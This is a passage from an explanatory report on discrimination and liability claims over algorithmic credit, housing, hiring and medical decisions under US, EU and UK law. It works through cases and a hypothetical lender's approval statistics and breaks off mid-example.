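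The parties in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al* settled before anyone had to prove which factor mattered. The court gave final approval to the $2.275 million settlement on November 20, 2024, according to the case page of Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the claimants. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers two classes, one of which consists of Black and Hispanic voucher holders in Massachusetts who lost housing because of their scores. *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that, for five years, landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. SafeRent admitted no fault and maintained that its scores were lawful, according to Fortune (2024).

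The same company, under its former name CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, won a case about a different product, CrimSAFE, which searched for applicants' criminal records. Landlords chose which types of offense it flagged and how far back it looked, and then decided whom to reject. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies, but that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal in question. SafeRent's landlords also chose their own minimum scores, but allegedly had no say in how the company calculated the scores. That difference may explain the outcomes, although the SafeRent ruling only tested the allegations, while the CoreLogic case went to trial.

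### Calculating the disparity

The lender in the running example approved 60% of group A's applicants and 42% of group B's. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives the approval ratio:

42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment, not lending, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the lender would have had to approve 960 people from group B instead of 840.

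A significance test shows whether chance could plausibly account for the gap. The lender approved 56.4% of all applicants, so:

z = (0.60 − 0.42) ÷ √[0.564 × 0.436 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)] ≈ 14.5

Courts often treat a z of two or three as significant. At 14.5, chance is practically impossible as an explanation.

The two measures can give conflicting results. A small lender that approved 48 of 80 applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B would have a ratio of 0.67 but a z of only 1.6. A large lender with 80,000 applicants from group A and 20,000 from group B, and approval rates of 60% and 58%, would have a ratio of 0.97 but a z of 5.2. The small lender's gap could be due to chance. The large lender's gap is almost certainly real, but a court may consider it too small to matter.

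Neither number is adjusted for income, debts or repayment history. The lender would probably compare applicants with similar finances and argue that the gap shrinks. The claimant should check which factors the lender controlled for, because if length of residence is the proxy, comparing only people with the same length of residence removes the effect she is complaining about.

These calculations use the model's actual decisions, so an unreliable surrogate doesn't affect them. But they require knowing each applicant's group, and US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race except in mortgage lending. Investigators therefore often estimate race from names and addresses, which adds some error.

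### Justifying the practice and finding an alternative

Under Title VII, once the claimant has proved a disparity and its cause, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. ECOA's former test was similar. Under the old commentary, which the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) reproduces, a lender's practice had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

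An unreliable explanation can undermine this defense. The lender might use its surrogate to argue that the model refuses people mainly because of their debts, which matter to repayment. But the surrogate's decision differs from the model's in 20% of group B's cases, so the claimant's expert can object that the lender is defending a simplified copy of the model, and that the copy is least accurate for the group bringing the claim.

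The lender could drop the surrogate and show that the real model predicts repayment well. This is better evidence, but it justifies only the model as a whole. Showing that length of residence is necessary requires removing that factor, retraining the model and comparing the results.

Suppose the developer does so, and the new model approves 59% of group A and 49% of group B. The approval ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.83, and the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 4.0% to 4.1%. The lender would make 60 more loans and have about eight more defaults. The claimant would call the new model a less discriminatory alternative. The lender would reply that it doesn't serve the purpose equally well, and a court would have to decide whether a difference of 0.1 percentage points matters.

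A wrong explanation can also lead a developer to miss a fairer model. If the explanation attributes the gap between groups to length of employment, the developer may remove that factor, find that the gap barely changes and conclude that no fairer model exists. A lender that reported this conclusion to a court in good faith would be wrong, and the claimant would need access to the model to show why.

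### The end of the effects test in lending

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (Executive Order 14281). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair lending examinations, according to Cooley.

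An executive order can't change a statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims themselves under Title VII, where Congress codified them in 1991. Borrowers are in a weaker position because ECOA never mentions disparate impact by name, and their claims relied on the "effects test" in Regulation B, which the CFPB removed effective July 21, 2026. The CFPB also added a statement that ECOA does not provide for the test.

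The CFPB based its argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact where a law refers to the consequences of an action and not just to the motive. The Fair Housing Act, for example, bans conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase and bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The CFPB concluded that the best reading of ECOA covers only intentional discrimination, and that the wording is clear enough to make the law's purpose irrelevant. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB also noted that the Supreme Court has not recognized disparate impact under every discrimination law.

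Two nonprofits and two fair lending consultancies are challenging the rule in federal court. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that "on the basis of" covers effects because the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate impact in employment. It adds that a Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA cites *Griggs*, that Regulation B contained the effects test from 1977, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

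Title VII's wording weakens the argument from *Griggs*. The statute uses "because of", while "on the basis of" was the Court's own phrase. Title VII also bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and ECOA has no similar wording. The history is better evidence for the critics, since lawmakers who cited *Griggs* presumably knew what it had decided. The outcome will depend largely on how far judges will look beyond the text. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), they don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading.

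Courts could also strike the rule down without interpreting ECOA. The challengers argue that a 32-day comment period was too short, that the CFPB skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, holds office unlawfully.

The challengers did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. Even if the challengers win, ECOA's good-faith defense may protect lenders from liability for what they did in the meantime.

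The rule may already be reducing testing. The two consultancies, one of which sells software for detecting and reducing bias in credit models, allege that they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. A lender that stops testing is less likely to discover a fairer model or to create evidence that it knew of a problem.

### Proxies and intent under the new rule

The CFPB kept one kind of claim about neutral factors. A lender still breaks the law if a factor serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on that characteristic.

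In the running example, the claimant would therefore need evidence that somebody chose length of residence in order to exclude group B. Group B's approval ratio of 0.70 would not be enough, even with proof that group B moves house more often and that the model penalizes moving. There may be no evidence of such a choice if the developer's software automatically selected length of residence from hundreds of candidate variables because it predicted repayment.

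Explanations matter more under this rule. Previously, a borrower could build a case on approval rates and leave the lender to defend the model. Now she needs a reason to suspect a particular factor and access to the documents showing why the lender uses it. If the letters never mention that factor, she may never ask for those documents.

### Which claims remain

The same model can be open to challenge in one field and not in another:

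| Field | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII and other federal laws | Title VII, mainly through private lawsuits |
| Rented homes and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act |
| Car loans, credit cards and student loans | ECOA | State law, or ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Home insurance | Fair Housing Act, where courts apply it | The same |
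| Health care | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Uncertain in private lawsuits |

The Fair Housing Act also covers loans secured on a home and loans for improving one. A bank that used the same scoring model for home-equity loans and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate impact claim over the home-equity loans, but probably not over the car loans. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. If the regulation were repealed, claimants could still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, which recognized these claims under the act itself.

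In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are bringing disparate impact claims against the developer of a screening tool. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's algorithms caused racial disparities in how it processed insurance claims. The judge dismissed part of their case and let the rest continue.

A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI systems. Hospitals and other health programs that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other protected characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The duty to identify tools covers inputs that measure a protected characteristic, so a hospital could overlook a tool that uses only a proxy. The rule does not require anyone to explain a tool's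 output to a patient. It is uncertain whether individuals can sue for disparate impact under Section 1557, because it draws on Title VI, a civil rights law under which the Supreme Court held in 2001 that they can't.

### State laws and the federal response

States can keep disparate impact liability whatever the CFPB decides. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a law against credit discrimination, and the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. Maryland wrote a discriminatory effects standard into its fair housing law in May 2026.

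Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, directly regulates AI in employment. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. They must also tell workers that they are using AI for these purposes. Because the ban covers discriminatory effects, claimants do not have to argue over whether a model can have a motive. The law names no proxy other than zip codes, so claims about other proxies have to rely on the general ban.

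Under Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, an employer's use of AI is no defense to a discrimination claim. But the claimant still has to prove discrimination, including intent in a disparate treatment case. The employer could still argue that it honestly believed certain facts about the claimant, since that defense doesn't depend on whether a person or software supplied them.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticized Colorado's original AI law for banning "algorithmic discrimination". The order did not overturn any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Older civil rights laws that apply to every lender or employer, whether or not they use software, are harder to challenge than laws written for AI.

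### The two allegations against Earnest

In 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its lending was biased and that it gave wrong reasons for its decisions. Earnest denied the allegations. The Attorney General brought both sets of allegations under a single law, the state's consumer protection statute, Chapter 93A.

The main allegation of bias concerned the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which a college's borrowers default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing model used this rate until September 2017, so an applicant with a perfect repayment record could lose points because others from her college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that this factor penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. The document gives no approval rates,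 so outsiders can't calculate a ratio like the lender's 0.70.

She also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, which risked discriminating by national origin. Until 2018, its staff could override the model without written rules. Earnest designed a later model partly or wholly to replicate its earlier decisions, and allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact.

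The inaccurate reasons may have made the bias harder to discover. Earnest's models used educational factors, including the default rate, and the menu from which employees picked reasons lacked some of these factors at various times. An applicant disadvantaged by her college's default rate could therefore have been given a different reason and had no cause to question the rate. The Attorney General did not allege that Earnest had arranged the menu to hide the bias.

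Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and school rankings, drop the green-card rule, and report to the state on its compliance for several years. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office presents the agreement as a warning to other lenders in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

Another state could bring much of this case today. The allegation about inaccurate notices relied on an ECOA duty that the CFPB did not change. The allegation about the default rate relied partly on ECOA's effects test, which is now much weaker, but the Attorney General also called the practice unfair under state law. No judge ruled on that argument, and it might not always succeed. In the SafeRent case, Judge Kelley dismissed the claims under Chapter 93A because the renters had alleged nothing egregious enough to count as unfair.

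### Whether a worse explanation is itself unequal treatment

In the lender example, the main reason given is wrong in 5% of refusal letters to group A and 20% of those to group B. Someone in group B could argue that this difference is itself discrimination, even if the refusals were fair. No one appears to have tried this claim.

The claimant could invoke ECOA, which covers any aspect of a credit transaction, or the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in the "terms, conditions, or privileges" of renting or buying a home and in related services. In the Massachusetts case, SafeRent argued that Louis could not complain about terms because the property manager had never approved her for housing. Judge Kelley disagreed at that early stage, holding that discrimination in the application process could affect the "privilege of renting". But Louis had lost an apartment, so a court could accept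 her claim and still decide that a letter sent after a lawful refusal is not a term or privilege of renting or buying a home.

Under disparate treatment, the claimant would have to prove that the lender gave group B worse explanations on purpose. A surrogate that fits the larger group better gives group B worse explanations without anyone intending it. The claim would be more plausible if a lender's language model wrote less informative letters to applicants with Muslim names than to otherwise identical applicants with Christian names, because religion would have directly changed the letter. The lender could still deny any discriminatory motive.

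Disparate impact fits better. The challenged practice is the use of a particular explanation tool, which the claimant can identify without knowing how the scoring model works. The lender would compare the rates of correct letters, which are 80% for group B and 95% for group A. That ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths guideline. The claimant would compare the rates of wrong letters, because group B's is four times group A's. The significance test gives a z of about 15.3 either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

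The lender would struggle to justify the tool. It has a legitimate need to produce thousands of letters cheaply, but no legitimate need to send inaccurate ones. If the lender can calculate the reasons directly from the scoring model, as the auditors in the example did, the claimant can propose that method as an alternative. It would be more accurate for both groups and would not change any credit decisions.

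She would still have to show harm. The notice rules also give her a simpler claim, which doesn't require her to prove her group membership or anyone else's error rate. The main benefit of the discrimination claim would be a court order to fix the tool for the whole group.

Since July 2026, it has been hard to bring a discrimination claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) without proof of intent. The best remaining federal test case would be against a mortgage lender, because it must give applicants accurate reasons under ECOA and can be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. A case against a landlord would be weaker because landlords have no such duty to give reasons.

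## Discrimination claims in Europe

EU discrimination law doesn't require proof of intent, unlike ECOA as the CFPB now reads it. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic, even unintentionally. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule or practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification.

### What the directives cover

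Four main directives make up EU equality law, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). They protect different groups in different fields:

| Directive | Characteristic | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Employment, social protection, education, goods and services, including housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Employment |
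| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Employment |

Credit is a service, so these directives help a refused borrower if groups A and B differ in ethnic origin or sex, but not if they differ in age or religion. Many national laws go further. A newer directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, also bans discrimination on a much longer list of grounds in the conditions for getting a loan.

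### Justifying a disadvantage

A lender can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, readily treats the use of an algorithm as a practice for this purpose. Predicting who will repay is an easy aim to defend, but replacing loan officers with software purely to save money would probably be harder to justify.

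Necessity is harder to show. The lender must use the least discriminatory option reasonably available, and the practice must also strike an acceptable balance between the lender's interests and the applicants'. In the lender example, retraining the model without length of residence narrowed the gap between the groups but led to about eight extra defaults in 5,700 loans. Once a claimant in Europe has shown the disadvantage, the lender has to prove that it needs the original model to avoid those defaults. Under Title VII, a US worker has to produce the alternative herself.

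Scholars disagree about whether a model's accuracy is enough to justify using it. Kelly-Lyth discusses Philipp Hacker's argument that a model with real predictive power will usually outperform human judgment, and that its user doesn't have to explain why each factor matters. She replies that a model can accurately predict unfair outcomes. If biased managers decide who gets promoted, a hiring model that predicts promotions will be accurate because it has learned the managers' preferences. She wants courts to make an employer explain why the model's factors suit the employer's aim, but accepts that existing case law may not go that far.

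An employer might also argue that its model, though biased, is less biased than the managers it replaces. Kelly-Lyth thinks this defence would probably succeed if the model is the least biased option, though a practice that is justified today may no longer be justified once a better option is available.

Courts rarely reach these arguments in direct discrimination cases, because the directives allow only narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement and some differences of treatment by age. In *Test-Achats*, the CJEU rejected the use of sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. A lender whose model discriminates directly would therefore normally lose even if its forecasts were very accurate.

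### Whether a close proxy is direct discrimination

Because of this difference, a lot depends on how the law classifies proxies. Most scholars have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, but in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that some commonly used algorithms may discriminate directly.

Three scholars argue that automated decisions can be direct discrimination in two kinds of case. In the first, the criterion is inseparable from a protected characteristic. The CJEU held in *Dekker* that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although pregnancy and sex aren't the same thing. Kelly-Lyth argues that a model that gives a lower score for attending a girls' school would also discriminate directly. In the second kind, a protected characteristic influences the decision-maker, perhaps unconsciously.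 The three scholars argue that a model trained on the decisions of biased recruiters reproduces their bias, and that this should count as direct discrimination.

It isn't settled how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic. UK courts require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The standard example is a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of state retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so only men lost out. The CJEU is less strict. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous political, philosophical or religious signs can be direct discrimination, even though the ban would also apply to someone wearing a big political badge.

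Length of residence would almost certainly fail both tests. In the example with 200 applicants, 35 of the 100 recent movers belonged to group A, so many people outside group B also lost points. Even country of birth may not be close enough to ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans*, a Danish lender asked a car loan applicant for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia. The CJEU held that country of birth doesn't by itself establish ethnic origin.

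A model can, however, combine several loose proxies into a close one. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys. Attendance alone doesn't reveal a graduate's sex, but attendance combined with an age above a certain limit picks out only men. Courts have yet to decide how many inputs a claimant may combine in this way, which matters for credit models that use hundreds of inputs.

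The claimant must also show that the model used the proxy. Weerts and colleagues distinguish between whether a proxy can reveal group membership and whether the model uses it. For example, a photograph may reveal skin color even if a facial recognition system doesn't act on that information. They conclude from the case law that the proxy must have significantly influenced the outcome, but needn't have been the main cause. Changing the input to the real model gives better evidence of this influence than a surrogate model does.

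Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards her protected characteristic as a reason for doing so. That definition would be hard to apply to a lender that never knew which group an applicant belonged to, even if it used a close proxy for group membership.

*Dekker* is hard to reconcile with such a narrow view, because the employer's attitude to women didn't matter in that case. The argument for direct discrimination is therefore strong when a proxy is nearly inseparable from the protected characteristic. It is more speculative when a model has merely learned from biased decisions, because the case law on unconscious bias contains no clear test that a court could apply to a machine, as Weerts and colleagues acknowledge.

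Using a loose proxy can still be direct discrimination if a company chose it because of its link to a protected group. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian company mounted electricity meters at least six meters off the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't read them, and at normal height elsewhere. The CJEU held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin, and left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had. A lender that chose postcodes for reasons related to ethnic origin could not defend them as good predictors.

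### The order of proof

A refused applicant knows how the lender treated her but usually not why, and Dawson, in *Proving Discrimination*, identifies the reason as much the harder thing to prove. The directives therefore split the burden of proof:

1. The claimant proves facts from which a court may presume discrimination. For indirect discrimination, she shows that a practice puts her group at a particular disadvantage and that it affected her. For direct discrimination, she shows that the lender treated her worse than a comparable person, along with something that links this to her protected characteristic.
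2. The national court decides whether those facts are enough. If they aren't, she loses, even if the lender has explained nothing.
3. If they are enough, the burden shifts and the lender must prove that it did not discriminate. Against a direct claim, it has to show that the characteristic played no part in the decision. Against an indirect claim, it can disprove the disadvantage or justify the practice.

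A claimant can complete the first step without understanding the model. Kelly-Lyth argues that figures showing a disadvantage are enough at this step for an indirect discrimination claim. For a direct discrimination claim, she suggests adding a simulation in which an otherwise identical person without the protected characteristic gets a better result.

### Three rulings on missing information

The CJEU has ruled three times on claimants who could not see how a decision was made. None of these cases involved an algorithm, but the barristers' chambers Cloisters suggests in *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2* that the first could make a lack of transparency a central issue in litigation over software.

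That case was *Danfoss* (1989), which the Czech government's office summarizes in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*. A Danish company paid individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service, and no woman could tell why a man doing the same work earned more. A union acting for two women showed that men in their pay grades earned more on average. The CJEU held that the employer must prove that its pay system isn't discriminatory if the system totally lacks transparency and a female worker also shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average.

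In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), a teacher was rejected for a master's course in social work at University College Dublin and claimed that he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman it had accepted. To prove this, he asked for the other candidates' applications and scoring sheets, and the university offered him part of the information. The CJEU held that EU law gave him no right to the documents. But it added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the relevant EU directive, and told the Irish court to check whether it did so here. Even when a claimant obtains access, confidentiality rules can limit it.

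In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), a Russian-born engineer had applied twice for a software job in Germany. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason, and she asked for the file of the person it had hired. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) again found no right to the information, not even to know whether the company had hired anyone. But it held that a court may consider a refusal to give any access as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company didn't dispute her expertise but hadn't interviewed her either time it advertised the job.

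A refusal to explain can therefore support an inference of discrimination without deciding the case. In Meister's own case, the German Federal Labor Court dismissed her claim in 2013 for insufficient evidence of discrimination.

### A missing or wrong explanation from the lender

Suppose first that the lender gives a woman in group B no explanation. With no other evidence, *Meister* helps her only a little, and she will probably lose at the first step. If she can show the 18-point gap in approval rates, her case is much stronger, and the lender's silence adds to it. She could cite *Danfoss*, since an opaque scoring system and an average gap across 10,000 people resemble its two conditions. The lender would answer that *Danfoss* concerned people doing the same work, while the loan applicants differ in income and debts.

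A lender's failure to explain a decision harms its defence more once the burden of proof has shifted to it. Kelly-Lyth argues that a company that can't explain its algorithm may be unable to justify a disadvantage, and that it will lose a direct discrimination claim if it can't offer a nondiscriminatory explanation. An applicant may get an explanation earlier by using her rights under the GDPR and the AI Act, but these rights cover only the decision about her and don't show how the lender treated others.

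Suppose the letter gives length of employment as the reason when the model penalized length of residence. As in the United States, a false reason can support an inference of discrimination, but the lender can point out that group A received wrong reasons too. An honest belief in the wrong reason is a weaker defense in Europe, because direct discrimination doesn't require intent. If the burden of proof shifts to the lender, it must prove what its model did and can't rely on the letter or the surrogate.

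If the reasons given for refusals are wrong mainly for group B, the errors are linked to the group, but they are weak evidence that the refusals themselves were biased.

The claimant might do better to challenge the explanation tool itself as an indirectly discriminatory practice, much as she might in a US disparate impact claim. In Europe, the lender would have to prove that it had no better method reasonably available. A court would still have to accept that a worse explanation is a disadvantage in its own right, and no European court appears to have ruled on that. Kelly-Lyth makes a similar argument about facial recognition that works badly for Black women because it was trained mostly on photographs of white men. She finds it artificial to deny that these women are disadvantaged on grounds of race and sex. If courts accepted this argument, an explanation tool that works badly for an underrepresented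 group might discriminate directly.

### Who holds the evidence

| Fact | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|
| The claimant's own letter and data | The claimant |
| The logic applied to her case | The claimant, on request under the GDPR, subject to trade secrets |
| How often each group moves house | Anyone, if public statistics exist |
| Approval rates by group | The lender, if it knows each applicant's group |
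| The model, its training data and rejected alternatives | The lender or the developer |
| How often the explanations are wrong for each group | The lender or the developer, if either has tested them |

The fourth row is a particular problem for claims about ethnic origin. Lenders usually know an applicant's sex and age, but EU data protection law restricts the recording of ethnic origin, so the 18-point gap may exist even if no one can calculate it.

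Public statistics can partly fill this gap. If a census showed that group B moves house almost twice as often, and the lender admitted that its model penalizes moving, the claimant could argue that the practice is liable to disadvantage her group. She would miss this argument if the explanation wrongly cited job changes and she looked up statistics on those instead.

### The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010

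The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, also prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, and covers most protected characteristics in employment and services. A borrower can therefore bring claims under it over disability or religion that the four EU directives would not support. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) stresses that intention is immaterial to direct discrimination in the UK, and that removing a protected characteristic from a model doesn't avoid liability if the model uses an exact proxy for it.

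The act also splits the burden of proof. A court must find a breach if there are facts from which it could do so "in the absence of any other explanation", unless the defendant shows there was none. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant must first prove those facts, so a missing explanation is not enough on its own. The court did not require tribunals to hold it against an employer that the managers who made the decisions never testified.

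*Essop v Home Office* (2017) helps people challenge an opaque model. Civil servants had to pass a test before promotion, and ethnic minority and older candidates failed it more often, though nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference, only to show that the test disadvantaged their group and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. An applicant could use the same argument against a credit score without knowing which input caused their group's lower scores.

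The best-known British case on an algorithm ended without a ruling. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app in 2021 after a facial recognition check failed to match his photographs, and he claimed race discrimination. The company had answered early complaints about the technology by pointing to "robust human review", according to Legal Cheek's *Could you be fired by a robot*. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped fund the case, was concerned that Manjang had no clear way to challenge the decision. Uber Eats paid him a settlement in March 2024, before the final hearing.

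An indirect discrimination claim would have depended on the check's error rates and whether the company could justify them. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company that defends a check that is less accurate for some groups as the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. A tribunal could have asked whether a prompt human check would have worked as well. The case settled before a tribunal could decide that question or Kelly-Lyth's argument that lower accuracy for some groups should count as direct discrimination.

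### Equality bodies and Meta's job ads

Two national equality bodies ruled against Meta in 2025 over how Facebook chooses who sees job advertisements. Their evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which had posted real job ads in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and looked at who saw them. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs stereotypically done by men, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of the ads for jobs stereotypically done by women, such as preschool teacher (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*).

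In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect sex discrimination by Meta. Campaigners had shown a pattern without seeing any code, and the institute held that this pattern raised a presumption of discrimination. Meta acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm, and it failed to rebut the presumption because it couldn't prove that its system didn't discriminate. According to the broadcaster KVIA, the institute told the company to revise the algorithm.

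France's Défenseur des droits reached the same result in October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translated by HCAMag in *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*), but classed this as indirect discrimination, which left Meta room to argue that the treatment was justified. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors could well ask why treatment "because of" gender isn't direct discrimination. Meta rejected the decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

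An earlier Dutch case began when Breeze, a dating app, suspected that its own matching algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. The institute decided in 2023 that the suspicion was justified and that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination, according to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

Decisions by these two bodies aren't binding in the way a court judgment is, though a court may give them weight. They also show that outsiders can test some systems more easily than others. Anyone can buy an advertisement and check who was shown it, but outsiders have no similar way to test a lender's scoring model.

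### Remedies and group claims

The directives require sanctions that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and leave the details to national law. In Germany, a job applicant whom the employer wouldn't have hired anyway can get at most three months' pay for non-financial harm. British courts can award compensation for injured feelings with no statutory cap, but if the discrimination was indirect and unintentional, they must first consider other remedies, such as a declaration. Someone refused credit in Britain normally has six months to sue, compared with five years under ECOA. Claimants can't avoid these rules by suing under the EU's new product liability directive, because discrimination alone isn't grounds for compensation under it.

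Few individuals will pay for an expert on those terms, so group claims matter. The directives require countries to let associations support claimants or act on their behalf, but don't require collective actions. Kelly-Lyth considers whether many people could request their own data and pool it for a lawsuit, and finds practical barriers. She would rather have employers publish information about their algorithms in a standard format, so that unions and others could compare it.

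Some countries already give associations more power. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled for three unions against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose algorithm lowered riders' rankings for late cancellations even if they were on strike. The court found indirect discrimination and awarded the unions €50,000. The case showed that the company did adjust the rankings for accidents at work and faults in the app. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, the court therefore treated the algorithm's failure to consider other reasons for absence as a deliberate choice, not a technical limitation.

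Under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, consumer groups can sue when breaches of the GDPR or certain other laws harm many consumers. The equality directives aren't among those laws. In some countries, it may therefore be easier to bring a collective case over the lender's wrong explanations than over the gap in its approval rates.

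## Product liability and negligence

A borrower who is denied a loan and can't prove discrimination might sue the developer for selling a defective scoring model. She would usually lose before anyone examined the model, because product liability covers only a few kinds of harm, and a lost loan or job isn't normally one of them.

### The harms that count in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for defects even if it was careful. But Article 6 recognizes only three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

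A refused loan alone almost certainly does not create liability under the directive. Its recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, and under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". Pure economic loss is money lost without any injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details must bear any losses it causes. The directive would not make the agent's seller repay those customers.

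Lost money counts if it results from one of the listed harms. For example, someone injured by a machine can claim wages lost while recovering. A refused borrower could try to rely on this rule if the refusal made her ill, since personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. Ordinary distress or humiliation isn't enough, because Recital 21 requires a medically certified condition that affects her general state of health and could require treatment. If she were diagnosed with depression, she could claim for therapy and for wages lost during the illness, but not for losing the loan.

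She would still have to show that the model was defective, which would be difficult. Recital 30 bases defectiveness on a lack of safety, not on fitness for use. A model that misjudges who will repay is unfit for its purpose, but the public may not expect a credit score to protect applicants' mental health.

A product liability claim is more promising in health care, where a bad decision can injure someone directly. If a hospital's model wrongly left a patient out of a program for extra care and her condition worsened, her injury would be on the list of compensable damage. Discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim, but the words "by themselves" in recital 24 mean that a patient with a physical injury doesn't lose her claim because the product that injured her was also biased.

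### A diagnosis that comes too late

Suppose a clinician photographs a patient's back and runs the picture through a diagnostic tool. The patient has dark skin and several moles, one of which is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The tool correctly rates the picture as suspicious, but its heat map highlights a harmless mole. The clinician examines that mole, finds nothing wrong and sends the patient home. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds the melanoma, which has spread.

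The developer had tested the tool on pictures of known melanomas. These invented figures show how often it highlighted the right spot:

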